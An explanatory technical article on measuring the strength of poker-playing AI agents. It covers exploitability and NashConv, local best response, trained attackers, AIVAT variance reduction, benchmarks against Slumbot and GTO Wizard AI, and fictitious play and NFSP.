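Against random play in Kuhn poker, betting in the first seat is at least as good as checking with every card, and a best response wins 1/2 on average. In the second seat, the opponent checks and bets equally often, so the three cards are worth −3/4, 1/4 and 7/4, for an average of 5/12. NashConv is 1/2 + 5/12 = 11/12, and exploitability is half of that, 11/24 or 0.4583. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026), a set of fast card-game simulators, reports the same value for random play in Kuhn and 2.3736 in Leduc.

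*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports that computing an exact best response to a Leduc policy takes 30 microseconds. Johanson calculated that the plain method would take about ten years for limit hold'em at three billion game states per second. In 2011 he and his co-authors cut this to 76 days of computing on one processor, without approximation.

Most of the speedup came from avoiding repeated work. Both players see the same public cards and betting, so the program can walk the much smaller tree of public situations and handle all 1,326 possible private hands together. It then looks up the opponent's probabilities once per situation instead of once for every hand the counter-player might hold. Johanson and his co-authors estimated that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

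At a showdown, the program sorts the hands by strength, so it can value each hand using only the total reach probability of the weaker hands and of the stronger ones. This ran 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair of hands. Merging hands that differ only in suit made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent parts, which 72 processors could finish in just over a day.

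The new method for measuring exploitability revealed differences between programs that match results had not shown. Two programs from the 2010 competition, Hyperborean and Rockhopper, finished within about 3 mbb/h of each other in direct play, but Hyperborean was exploitable for 135 mbb/h and Rockhopper for 300.

### Factors of two and units

The same strategy can have different published scores because some papers report exploitability and others report NashConv, which is twice as large in a two-player game. Random play in Leduc scores 2.3736 in *BluffJAX* but 4.74 in Timbers and colleagues' table, which gives NashConv. In their text, they call a trained agent's NashConv of 4.78 its exploitability. A reader who compared that number with 2.3736 would think the agent was twice as bad as random play, when it was only slightly worse.

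Some authors score each seat separately, by comparing what a policy loses to a best response with the value of the game. In Kuhn poker, a best response wins 5/12 of a chip against the random first player and 1/18 against an equilibrium first player, so the random policy gives up 13/36, or 0.36, in the first seat. It gives up 5/9, or 0.56, in the second. The two amounts add up to 11/12, the same NashConv as before. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reproduces published results, uses exploitability throughout because the original papers differed in which measure they reported.

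Units vary too. Scores for Kuhn and Leduc are often in chips per hand, with an ante of one chip, and scores for hold'em are in mbb/h. Waugh and colleagues measured Leduc in thousandths of the smaller bet, which is 2 chips, so random play's exploitability of 2.3736 chips is about 1,187 on their scale. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026), a study of agents that learn their own model of a game, divides Leduc rewards by 13, the most a player can lose. On that scale random play has a NashConv of about 0.37. Readers can therefore use the score of random play to check which unit a published Leduc result uses and whether it includes the factor of two.

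### Reading a learning curve

Papers usually plot NashConv or exploitability against the amount of training. The plotted values may be for the current policy or the average policy, and one figure can mix the two. Srinivasan and colleagues plot the average policy for NFSP and the current policy for their own agents. This is reasonable because NFSP trains a network to play its average policy, while the other agents play their current one. But the figure doesn't show that NFSP's current policy would score as well as its average policy.

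The average policy can be much more exploitable than the current one because it still includes the poor policies from early training. In one run on Hyperborean's 2011 abstraction, CFR-BR's current policy was exploitable for 41.2 mbb/h and its average policy for 63.5 mbb/h. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an average is also hard to compute for a neural network, because the program may have to store large amounts of past play.

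A current policy can also get worse with more training. Reddi and colleagues trained several algorithms on Kuhn and Leduc in self-play, with 10 million samples and ten random seeds each. These included two general-purpose methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps, and PQN, which learns the value of each action. Both beat random play by a fair margin in Kuhn, but their exploitability tended to oscillate, so the final score depends on when training stops. Reporting the lowest exploitability reached would overstate a method's performance, because nobody could identify that point in a game too large for exact scoring.

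Versions of PPO and PQN that used NFSP's averaging did better in both games but still fell short of equilibrium in Leduc. Deep CFR came close to equilibrium in Kuhn after 100 iterations but did poorly in Leduc.

Exploitability curves can also differ in what their horizontal axis counts. One iteration of basic CFR visits the whole game tree, while a learning agent's step may be a single action, a hand or a network update. Holeček and Lisý train for 30,000 updates with 64 new games each, or 1.92 million games in total. Their agents also train on games generated by the learned model, but the horizontal axis excludes these because the study measures how much real play an agent needs. A curve that falls quickly on that axis may therefore fall slowly when plotted against computing time.

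Random seeds determine the network's starting weights and the cards it is dealt, so a single run can score well by luck. Choosing the best settings after seeing the scores makes this worse. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings for each algorithm in each game, with three seeds per setting. They then reran the five best settings with ten new seeds, so that the final scores did not include the luck that had helped those settings get selected.

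### Local best response

Exploitability can now be computed exactly for some games with millions of information states, but not for no-limit hold'em. A match against a strong program is not a substitute, because it can miss much of an agent's exploitability. In a test by Timbers and colleagues, a policy very close to equilibrium played 1,024 hands of Leduc against a trained agent with a NashConv of 4.78 and won 0.72 chips per hand, about 30% of what a best response would win.

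Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed local best response as a substitute for the exact method in no-limit hold'em. Local best response plays ordinary hands against the policy under test and can query how that policy would act with any private cards. It starts by treating every hand the opponent could hold as equally likely. After each of the opponent's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the policy would take that action with it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These are the reach probabilities of the exact method, computed only along the path that play takes.

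To choose its own action, the program assumes that both players will check or call from then on, unless the opponent folds at once. Let P be the chips in the pot, c the cost of calling, and w the probability of winning a showdown against the hands the opponent may hold. For a raise of a chips on top of the call, let f be the probability that the opponent folds, and w′ the probability of winning against the hands that do not fold. The estimated values, with folding counted as zero, are:

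$$U(\text{call})=wP-(1-w)c$$

$$U(\text{raise }a)=fP+(1-f)\big[w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\big]$$

Suppose the pot holds 300 chips, a call costs 100 and the program wins 20% of showdowns. Calling is worth 0.2 × 300 − 0.8 × 100 = −20 chips on average. If raising by 300 makes the opponent fold 60% of the time, and the program wins 10% of showdowns against the remaining hands, the raise is worth 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × (0.1 × 600 − 0.9 × 400) = 60 chips on average. Given this opponent's folding frequency, the program raises as a bluff.

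Local best response gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because no legal strategy can win more on average than a true best response. Lisý and Bowling played each hand twice with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. They found with 97.5% confidence that every competition program they tested was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/h, over four times the loss from always folding.

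Against the 2014 version of Hyperborean, local best response won 4,789 mbb/h using only bet sizes from Hyperborean's own reduced game, and 4,675 mbb/h using 56 sizes. Hyperborean did not have to translate any bets in the first case, so Lisý and Bowling attributed the loss to its card grouping.

The bound can still be far too low. A policy that always calls is exploitable for about 50 big blinds per hand when each player has 200. The best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything if its chance of winning is above one half. Local best response instead bets everything as soon as its chance passes one half, even with cards still to come, and won only 34 big blinds per hand. It won 49 when it was not allowed to bet before the turn.

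Local best response also won more against the competition programs when it waited to bet. With 56 bet sizes available from the start, it won only 574 mbb/h against the 2014 version of Hyperborean, about an eighth of what it won by waiting until the turn. Limited to folding and calling, it won 721 mbb/h. A true best response can never do worse when it has more options, so results like these show a weakness in the test.

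Local best response failed most clearly against the "full cards" program. It lost 536 mbb/h when limited to that program's own bet sizes, while an exact best response with the same sizes won 90 mbb/h. The loss shows only that local best response failed to exploit the policy, not that the policy is unexploitable.

### Trained best responses

Local best response also relies on a rule of thumb written for poker. Timbers and colleagues instead trained an attacker against the fixed policy. A neural network guides the attacker's search through possible continuations. Before each simulated continuation, the attacker draws the opponent's hidden cards with the correct probabilities, given the fixed policy and the actions so far.

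In Leduc, where NashConv can be computed exactly, a trained attacker that stored its values in a table recovered 99.6% of the NashConv of random play. The neural network version recovered 86% for random play and 93% for the trained agent, and took about 150 seconds, roughly five million times as long as the exact calculation. A trained attacker is therefore worth using only where exact scoring is infeasible.

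Timbers and colleagues also compared the two approximate methods on three simple hold'em policies with known exact scores. Their text describes the game as no-limit, but their table labels it limit. The exact score for always calling fits the table's label, since it is twice the 1,163 mbb/h that Johanson found in limit hold'em. The scores below are NashConv in big blinds per hand.

| Policy under test | Exact | Trained attacker | Local best response |
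|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Uniformly random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Neither method is better against every policy. Local best response does well against a policy that always calls, because it assumes exactly that behaviour, but it misses about a third of the available winnings against random play, where the attacker has to plan several actions ahead. Since both methods give lower bounds, a researcher can run both and keep the higher result.

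An attacker can also fail because it never wins a game and so has nothing to learn from. Timbers and colleagues thought this was why their attacker failed against later versions of a chess program they had trained. It succeeded against an early version but not against versions with at least twice as much training. A good score under this test may therefore mean that a policy is strong, or only that its weaknesses are hard to find by trial and error.

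Holeček and Lisý used trained attackers to score their agents on Battleship and 13-card Goofspiel (in which players bid cards for prizes), two games too large for exact NashConv. For each seat, they trained ten PPO attackers against the frozen policy for 3,000 updates each and evaluated every attacker over 100,000 games. The score was the sum of the best attacker's result from each seat. They warn that such scores are comparable only with scores from the same training budget, not with exact NashConv.

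Their check for failed attackers relies on the fact that a best response must win at least as much as the player's current policy, since the player can always keep that policy. An attacker that wins less has not trained for long enough. None of the scores based on the best of ten attackers failed this check. They also published scores that average the ten attackers, and one of those entries failed in two of its ten training runs.

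The lowest score in the table was 0.093, for the paper's own method after its full 30,000 updates on Goofspiel. With the best attacker in each seat instead of the average, the same policies scored 0.168. The method still had the lowest score in Goofspiel, but averaging made its policies look almost twice as hard to exploit.

The check catches only severe failures. Suppose a policy breaks even against itself but would lose a full chip to a perfect opponent. An attacker that wins a tenth of a chip from it passes the check despite missing 90% of the weakness.

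## Scoring against fixed opponents

Exact exploitability is infeasible to compute for full-size no-limit hold'em, so researchers also play an agent against a fixed opponent, whose policy does not change during the test, and report the agent's average winnings per hand. This works in a game of any size. The result depends on which opponent the researchers choose and, over a short match, on luck.

### Kinds of fixed opponent

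The simplest opponents ignore their cards and always fold, always call, always bet everything, or pick a legal action at random. Rule-based players follow instructions that a person wrote. *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for no-limit hold'em research, supplies ten simple opponents, including one that raises with any cards and one that calls a bet only with the best possible hand. It also supplies a much stronger rule-based player, whose tens of thousands of lines of code cover about a million situations.

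In Kuhn and Leduc, researchers can create a fixed opponent of almost any quality by stopping CFR after a set number of iterations and freezing the policy. CFR500, which appears in tests of actor-critic methods, is the policy after 500 iterations. If CFR runs until it converges, the policy is close to an equilibrium.

For hold'em, the Annual Computer Poker Competition supplied strong opponents until it ended in 2018. The poker magazine Card Player reported that the ninth competition involved about 50 million hands. The organisers ranked no-limit programs in two ways. "Total bankroll" added up each program's winnings against all the others, so a program could do well by winning a lot from weak entrants. "Instant runoff" repeatedly removed the lowest scorer, which favoured programs that did well against the strongest.

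Eric Jackson's Slumbot came second in the 2016 no-limit runoff and won the competition in 2018. It plays from a lookup table that Jackson computed by running CFR on a reduced game. The computation took about 250,000 core hours and 2 terabytes of memory, according to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018). Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm say in *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing* that he used chance-sampled CFR, which samples deals instead of working through them all, and grouped cards by hand-crafted poker features. People could first play Slumbot on a website, and in 2021 Jackson released an interface that lets other programs play it.

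Results against Slumbot can be hard to compare. Lisý and Bowling's table for the 2016 competition shows Slumbot losing to the winner, Baby Tartanian8, by 12 ± 10 mbb/h. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* gives Baby Tartanian8's margin over Slumbot as 36 ± 12. Different versions or match conditions could explain the gap, so a reported win rate against Slumbot should include the version and date.

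A newer public opponent is GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that computes its policy during play. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/h over 150,000 hands. Its owners plan to keep improving it, so scores from different years may be against different versions.

### Reference points in mbb/h

A player who always folds loses 750 mbb/h, the average of the 500 mbb blind in one seat and the 1,000 mbb blind in the other. Some papers instead report big blinds per hundred hands, where one big blind per hundred hands equals 10 mbb/h.

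A player who always folds loses 750 mbb/h only if the opponent takes the blinds every time. In the tests of *DeepStack* (2017), local best response won 250 mbb/h from such a player when local best response could not bet or raise, because the folder could then check in the big blind. Provost and colleagues measured a loss of 646 ± 33 mbb/h against GTO Wizard AI. The small blind acts first before the flop, and the folder wins 500 mbb each time GTO Wizard AI folds there. If GTO Wizard AI folds a fraction f of its small-blind hands, the average loss is 750 × (1 − f), so a loss of 646 suggests that it folds about 14% of them.

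| Player | Opponent | Result (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Always bets everything | GTO Wizard AI | −3,806 |
| Random legal actions | GTO Wizard AI | −2,849 |
| Always checks or calls | GTO Wizard AI | −2,411 |
| Always folds | GTO Wizard AI | −646 |
| Slumbot | GTO Wizard AI | −194 |
| GPT-5.3, the best language model tested | GTO Wizard AI | −160 |
| Top human professionals | Libratus | −147 |
| Act1, third in the 2016 competition | The top two programs | −17 |

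Players who put in chips without looking at their cards lose several times as much as a player who always folds. The differences between strong programs are small enough that they can easily fail to show up in a match.

### How many hands a match needs

A single hand of no-limit hold'em can swing by hundreds of big blinds, while the difference in skill between two good players is a few hundredths of a big blind per hand. If σ is the standard deviation of the result of one hand and n is the number of independent hands, the uncertainty of the average is:

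$$\text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the standard deviation is roughly 20 big blinds per hand, the standard error after 100,000 hands is 20/√100,000, or about 0.063 big blinds per hand (63 mbb/h). After a million hands it is 20 mbb/h. A professional's typical margin of about 50 mbb/h would be two standard errors from zero only after 640,000 hands.

People cannot play that many hands. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. Claudico lost by more than 90 mbb/h, which professionals consider a huge margin, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. The later match against Libratus took 20 days and had a prize pool of $200,000, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*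 (2026).

### Seat swaps, duplicate deals and AIVAT

Playing both seats equally often removes the bias from positional advantage, which playing more hands would not reduce. In Leduc, the second seat is worth about 0.086 chips per hand, so an agent that always sat there would appear to beat an equally strong opponent.

Duplicate matches also remove some of the luck of the deal. Two programs play a series of hands, then swap seats and replay the same cards with their memories erased, so each plays the cards the other held. Some luck remains because the programs choose some actions at random, and because the same cards can lead to a large pot in one run and an early fold in the other.

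AIVAT removes more of the noise by adjusting the score of each hand after play. Burch and colleagues combined three corrections:

- **Chance.** Suppose an agent needs a heart on the river. A heart comes one time in five and raises the estimated value of its position to +8 big blinds, while any other card lowers it to −2. The average before the card is 0. AIVAT subtracts 8 from the score when the heart comes and adds 2 when it does not.
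- **Private cards.** The opponent cannot see the agent's cards, so it would have acted the same way whatever the agent held. AIVAT replaces the one actual result with an average over all the hands the agent could have held, weighted by how likely its policy was to play each of them this way.
- **The agent's own choices.** If the policy bluffs 30% of the time, whether it bluffs on a given hand is also luck. AIVAT treats the choice like a card from the dealer and corrects for it in the same way.

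The first and third corrections average zero even when the value estimates are poor. In the river example, subtracting 8 one time in five and adding 2 four times in five cancels out, and the corrections would cancel with any other pair of estimates. Burch and colleagues proved that the whole estimator is unbiased, so poor estimates only leave more noise in the score, and an agent cannot raise its expected score by adapting its play to the method.

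They tested it on a million hands of no-limit hold'em with stacks of 100 big blinds. The first two columns below are their measurements, converted to big blinds, and the third follows from the formula above.

| Scoring method | Deviation per hand (big blinds) | Hands needed for a standard error of 20 mbb/h |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 13.0 | 421,000 |
| Chance corrections | 10.6 | 283,000 |
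| Chance corrections and private cards | 8.0 | 161,000 |
| AIVAT | 4.0 | 41,000 |

AIVAT needs the complete policy of at least one player, including what that player would have done with other cards. If the other player's policy is unknown, that player's random choices still add noise. How much noise AIVAT removes also depends on how well the value estimates fit the players. In Leduc, with estimates taken from the same equilibrium that both players used, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation. Against a player who called or raised at random, it removed between 48% and 75%, depending on whose policy the researchers used.

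Reliance on AIVAT has narrowed the choice of opponents for testing language models. Provost and colleagues paid $1,915 for GPT-5.4 to play 5,000 hands, so a million-hand test is impractical. *PokerSkill* (2026) tests language models only against GTO Wizard AI, partly because no other public no-limit opponent comes with AIVAT. It estimates that other opponents would require about 30 times as many hands, whereas Burch and colleagues measured a roughly tenfold reduction from AIVAT.

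### What a win rate cannot show

Even a precise win rate against a fixed opponent describes only that pairing. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays paper wins every game against one that always plays rock, but it is maximally exploitable because always playing scissors beats it every time. The three choices beat one another in a cycle, so none is the strongest.

Poker has cycles too. Take three Kuhn policies that always bet and call with the King, never bet the Queen, and fold the Jack to a bet. They differ only in two habits. The Nit never bets the Jack and folds the Queen to a bet. The Bluffer always bets the Jack when nobody has bet yet, and folds the Queen to a bet. The Caller never bets the Jack and always calls with the Queen. Working through the six deals in both seats gives these average winnings, in chips per hand, for the policy named in each row:

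| | Against the Nit | Against the Bluffer | Against the Caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nit | 0 | −1/4 | +1/6 |
| Bluffer | +1/4 | 0 | −1/12 |
| Caller | −1/6 | +1/12 | 0 |

The Bluffer beats the Nit, the Nit beats the Caller, and the Caller beats the Bluffer. Testing only against the Nit would rank the Bluffer first and the Caller last, while testing only against the Bluffer would rank the Caller first. The Bluffer wins a quarter of a chip per hand from the Nit, the most any policy can win from the Nit. A best response wins 5/12 of a chip per hand from the Bluffer, almost as much as the 11/24 it wins from random play.

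A near-equilibrium opponent avoids this problem, since nobody can beat it by much, but playing against one doesn't show how well an agent exploits weak players. Li and colleagues note that an equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors only ties with an opponent that always plays rock. The same happens in poker. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) calculates what an equilibrium policy wins in Kuhn poker from a range of flawed players. Averaged over the two seats, it wins exactly nothing from the Nit or from a "maniac" that always bluffs with the Jack and always calls with the Queen. A perfect counter-player would win a quarter of a chip per hand from either.

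Provost and colleagues define an expected-value mistake as an action that an equilibrium player would never take and that loses chips against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is taking a reasonable action too often or too rarely. They write that their benchmark detects only expected-value mistakes, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponent. Language models rarely vary their play with a given hand, so Provost and colleagues expect them to be highly exploitable. GPT-5.3's smaller loss (160 mbb/h, against 194 for Slumbot) therefore does not show that it is the sounder player. The uncertainty ranges of the two results also overlap.

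Match results and exploitability can disagree among specialised programs too. In the 2016 competition Slumbot beat Act1, but local best response won up to 4,020 mbb/h from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1. Both figures are lower bounds on exploitability, so they do not prove that Act1 was less exploitable, but they give no reason to rank it as more exploitable than Slumbot.

### Meeting the opponent in training or only in the test

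A win rate also means different things depending on whether the agent trained against the opponent. An agent that did faced an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and the best it can do is learn a best response to that one player. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* gives a rough guideline that computing an equilibrium in a large game takes about 1,000 times as much computation as computing a best response.

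An agent trained only against the Nit should therefore play like the Bluffer. Its score would show that the learning algorithm can find a weakness, but would give almost no information about how the agent plays against anyone else. Li and colleagues deliberately train an attacker this way to estimate exploitability.

If an agent trains in self-play and meets the fixed opponent only in the test, its score measures how well its general policy does against that player. An equilibrium policy can get a mediocre score because it does not adjust to exploit the opponent's mistakes. A direct comparison with an agent that trained against the same opponent would favour that agent.

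### Exploiting weak play as a skill

The computer poker group at the University of Alberta says it aims to lose as little as possible, rather than to win the most from a particular player. Murgoci and colleagues argue that this aim leaves out part of the game. People usually play hundreds or thousands of hands against the same opponents, and good players adjust to what they see, while an equilibrium agent treats every hand as if it were the first.

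The agent AlphaExploitem extends AlphaHoldem, which learned no-limit hold'em through self-play. It keeps AlphaHoldem's separate inputs for the cards and for the betting in the current hand, and adds a record of every earlier hand in the session. One transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences, condenses each earlier hand into a list of numbers. A second transformer combines these lists into a description of the session. The agent uses this description and the current hand to choose an action.

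The agent trained with PPO against its strongest earlier versions, a sample of other earlier versions, and a set of hand-written flawed players, seven in Kuhn and eight in Leduc. One Leduc player raises 95% of the time, and another folds 95% of the time when it can. Murgoci and colleagues then tested the agent against these hand-written players and against others it had not trained against, seven in Kuhn and twelve in Leduc. One of the new Leduc players bets heavily without a pair and mostly checks or calls with one.

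The table gives average winnings per hand over eight training runs. The best-response row averages the published maximum for each opponent in the group.

| | Leduc, training opponents | Leduc, new opponents | Kuhn, training opponents | Kuhn, new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AlphaExploitem, earlier hands hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
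| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Best response | 1.53 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Murgoci and colleagues label their results sometimes in big blinds and sometimes in chips. The unit appears to be chips with an ante of one, because their best-response value for random play in Leduc is 2.375, close to the known exploitability of random play, 2.3736 chips.

Hiding the earlier hands from AlphaExploitem cut its Leduc winnings by about half, although the network and its training were the same. Without those hands, it won no more from the new opponents than an equilibrium policy did. This is good evidence that the agent adapts during a session. An AlphaHoldem-style agent trained only in self-play won about 0.5 from the training opponents in Leduc, but the difference between the two agents' results also reflects AlphaExploitem's practice against flawed players.

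Raw winnings make the evidence that AlphaExploitem's skill transfers to new opponents look stronger than it is. AlphaExploitem won slightly more from the new Leduc players than from the familiar ones, but the new players were more exploitable. As a share of the best-response average, its winnings fell from 72% to 60% in Leduc and from 94% to about half in Kuhn. No agent that has to infer its opponent's policy, as AlphaExploitem does, could reach 100%, because a best response is tailored to that policy from the first hand. The new players were also variations on the same broad styles as the familiar ones, and nearly all of them kept one policy throughout.

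An agent that departs from equilibrium to exploit others may become exploitable. Murgoci and colleagues tested for this by playing AlphaExploitem against a frozen equilibrium policy, and in Leduc it came close to breaking even. The Nit and the maniac break even in Kuhn against the same kind of opponent, so this result does not rule out large weaknesses. Murgoci and colleagues report no exploitability score for AlphaExploitem. A direct test would use an opponent that folds often early in a session, waits for the agent to start bluffing more, and then calls. Only one of the new players changed style during a session, a Kuhn player that switched every 50 hands between folding everything and playing like the maniac.

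## Neural fictitious self-play

Self-play may never settle in games with hidden information if each player keeps switching to a best response to the other's latest policy. Heinrich and Silver describe NFSP as the first deep reinforcement learning method known to approach an equilibrium through self-play. It adapts a rule from around 1950, under which a player responds to the opponent's average past play rather than its most recent play.

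### Why answering the latest policy goes in circles

Kuhn poker has a small example of the problem. Suppose the first player always opens with a check and both players make the obvious choices with the other cards. Two decisions remain: whether the first player calls a bet with the Queen, and whether the second player bluffs with the Jack. The first player's average winnings, in chips per hand, are:

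| | Second player never bluffs | Second player always bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| First player folds the Queen | 0 | −1/6 |
| First player calls with the Queen | −1/6 | +1/6 |

A player's best response is to bluff against an opponent who folds, call against one who bluffs, and stop bluffing against one who calls. If two players both switch to a best response after every round, they therefore return to their starting strategies every four rounds.

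Averaging the policies in this cycle does not produce an equilibrium. Over four rounds, the first player calls half the time and the second player bluffs half the time, but at equilibrium both frequencies are one third. Against a first player who calls half the time, the second player should never bluff.

Heinrich and Silver point out that the same procedure reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games without hidden information. But when they simulated it with exact best responses in a game with hidden information, it did not converge.

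### Fictitious play

In *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949), George Brown proposed what is now called fictitious play. Each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past choices. The result is the pair of averages, not the players' latest choices.

In the Kuhn example, suppose the players start by folding and never bluffing, and an indifferent player repeats the previous choice. The first player's average calling frequency rises to 80% after 10 rounds, falls to 24% after 34 and rises to 53% after 55. The average bluffing frequency is 75% after 4 rounds, 12% after 25 and 45% after 40. Both players still jump between extremes, but round t has a weight of only 1/t in the average, so the swings around one third shrink.

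Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that the players' average strategies approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Her proof works by induction on the size of the game. Over a long stretch of rounds, each action has a running total of what it would have earned against the opponent's past play. If every action was a best response at some point in the stretch, no total can be far below the highest, because one round changes a total by at most the largest payoff. If some action was never a best response, the players never chose it during the stretch, so they were in effect playing a smaller game, and the theorem for that game limits how much the gap between the players' totals can grow. That gap divided by the number of rounds is the NashConv of the average strategies.

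The proof guarantees only very slow convergence. If the two players have m and n deterministic policies, its bound on NashConv shrinks as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where t is the number of rounds. In Kuhn poker the players have 27 and 64 such policies, so halving the bound would take 2⁸⁹ times as many rounds.

Fictitious play usually does far better than this. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that it converges at a rate of 1/√t, which means that halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. CFR has a guarantee of that order, and Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, cited the conjecture as a sign that fictitious play might match CFR.

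The conjecture is false. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a game with ten actions per player in which halving the gap takes eight times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that no fixed polynomial rate holds for all games. For every whole number k from 2 upward, they built a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player and a rate of t^(−1/k). With 20 actions, halving the gap takes sixteen times as many rounds. Both papers use games designed to converge slowly and do not show that poker behaves this way, but methods based on fictitious play can no longer be assumed to share CFR's guarantee.

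### Averaging over whole hands

Fictitious play in its original form treats a complete policy as a single action, which is hopeless for Leduc with its more than 10⁸⁶ deterministic policies. Heinrich and colleagues worked out how to do the same averaging one information state at a time. The average has to weight each policy by the probability that the player, following it, would have reached that state:

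$$\sigma(s,a)\propto \lambda_1 x_1(s)\,\pi_1(s,a)+\lambda_2 x_2(s)\,\pi_2(s,a)$$

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the shares of the two policies in the mixture, and x₁(s) and x₂(s) are the probabilities that the player's own actions under each policy lead to state s. Suppose one Kuhn poker policy always checks the Queen and then calls a bet, while another checks the Queen only one time in ten and then folds to a bet. In an equal mixture, a player who has checked the Queen and faces a bet is ten times as likely to be following the first policy as the second. The mixture therefore calls with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%. Averaging the two policies' calling probabilities directly would give 50%.

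Heinrich and colleagues compared this weighting with an older rule that ignored it, running each for 400,000 iterations in Leduc and repeating the experiment five times. The older rule's exploitability stayed noisy, while the weighted version, which they called XFP, came much closer to equilibrium in every run.

XFP still goes through the whole game in each iteration, so the same paper introduced fictitious self-play, which replaces both exact steps with learning from sampled hands. Reinforcement learning estimates the best response, and a model of the player's own past behaviour estimates the average strategy. With 300 seconds of computing, XFP clearly outperformed fictitious self-play in ordinary Leduc but learned more slowly in a 60-card version.

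The gap was wider on a single limit hold'em river round, where an expert had specified which hands each player was likely to hold. Fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while XFP was still above 0.26 after 300. Sampling concentrates computation on the likely hands, whereas XFP does as much computation for rare hands as for common ones.

### Two networks and two memories

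Fictitious self-play in 2015 still kept its average policy as counts for each information state. NFSP replaces the counts with a neural network and learns the best response with a second one. Each seat has its own agent, and in Leduc training went as follows:

1. Before each hand, the agent picks one of its two policies. With probability 0.1 it plays its approximate best response, and otherwise it plays its average policy.
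2. It plays the whole hand with that policy. After each of its actions, it stores the information state, the action, the reward and the next information state in its first memory.
3. If it is playing the best response, it also stores each information state and the action it took there in its second memory.
4. After every 128 steps of play, it draws random batches of 128 records and updates each network twice.

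The first network estimates the value of every action, and the best-response policy takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random exploration. Training moves each estimate Q(s, a) towards a target:

$$r+\max_{a'}Q'(s',a')$$

If a call ends the hand and wins 5 chips, the target is 5. If the hand continues, the immediate reward r is zero, and the target is the highest value that Q′ gives to any action in the agent's next information state s′. Q′ is an older copy of the network, which the agent refreshes every 300 updates so that the target does not change with every update. This is the deep Q-network (DQN) method, previously used to train agents to play Atari video games from raw screen input.

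The first memory is a circular buffer of 200,000 records, in which new records overwrite the oldest. It holds recent play because the agent needs a best response to its opponent's current play.

The second network learns to predict which action the agent's best responses have taken in each information state. Its training data must represent the agent's whole history, so its memory is a reservoir of 2 million records. Once the reservoir is full, the nth record enters with probability 2 million divided by n and replaces a random older one, so every record produced so far has that same probability of being in the memory.

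Because the agent picks a policy for a whole hand, the records in the reservoir are also weighted by reach probability, without the agent having to compute it. A past best response that rarely reached an information state left few records for that state.

### Why the agent plays its best response one hand in ten

In fictitious play, each agent learns a best response to its opponent's average policy. If both agents always played their average policies, the best-response network could still learn, because a DQN agent can learn about a policy it is not playing. But the reservoir would stay empty, because it stores only best-response actions. If both agents always played their best responses, the reservoir would fill quickly, but each agent would learn to respond to the other's latest policy instead of its average policy.

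As a compromise, each agent plays its best response with probability 0.1 and its average policy otherwise. Both agents therefore play their average policies in 81% of hands and their best responses in only 1%. Each agent faces an opponent that plays its average policy 90% of the time and its latest best response 10% of the time.

Heinrich and Silver also had a theoretical reason for the mixture. An opponent's average strategy moves towards its latest best response, so mixing in some of that response amounts to predicting where the average will go next. They took this idea from *Dynamic fictitious play, dynamic gradient play, and distributed convergence to Nash equilibria* (Shamma and Arslan, 2005), which studied players that respond to such forecasts in continuous time. The right amount of anticipation, which depends on the game, can make play more stable near an equilibrium.

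### Results in Leduc

Heinrich and Silver tuned the training settings by hand for a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, then reused them for other network sizes. Larger networks did consistently better, and NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06. XFP usually needs about 1,000 full passes through the game to get that low.

It is slightly uncertain whether the 0.06 figure averages the two seats or adds them. Heinrich and Silver define exploitability as an average payoff, which suggests averaging, but the 2015 paper on fictitious self-play added the seats. Depending on the convention, 0.06 is between 1.3% and 2.5% of random play's exploitability. Either way, the agent had learned most of what there is to learn in Leduc from played hands alone, though a table-based method can solve this game more precisely.

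They then changed one component at a time:

- **Sliding window.** When the second memory kept only the most recent behaviour, learning diverged. The network was then averaging over recent best responses only, which brings the procedure closer to answering the latest policy.
- **More mixing.** With the best response played in half of all hands, exploitability stopped improving at a worse level. Heinrich and Silver thought that this much anticipation most likely broke the stability conditions for the game.
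- **A reservoir that favours recent records.** This version still learned, but its results were noisy.

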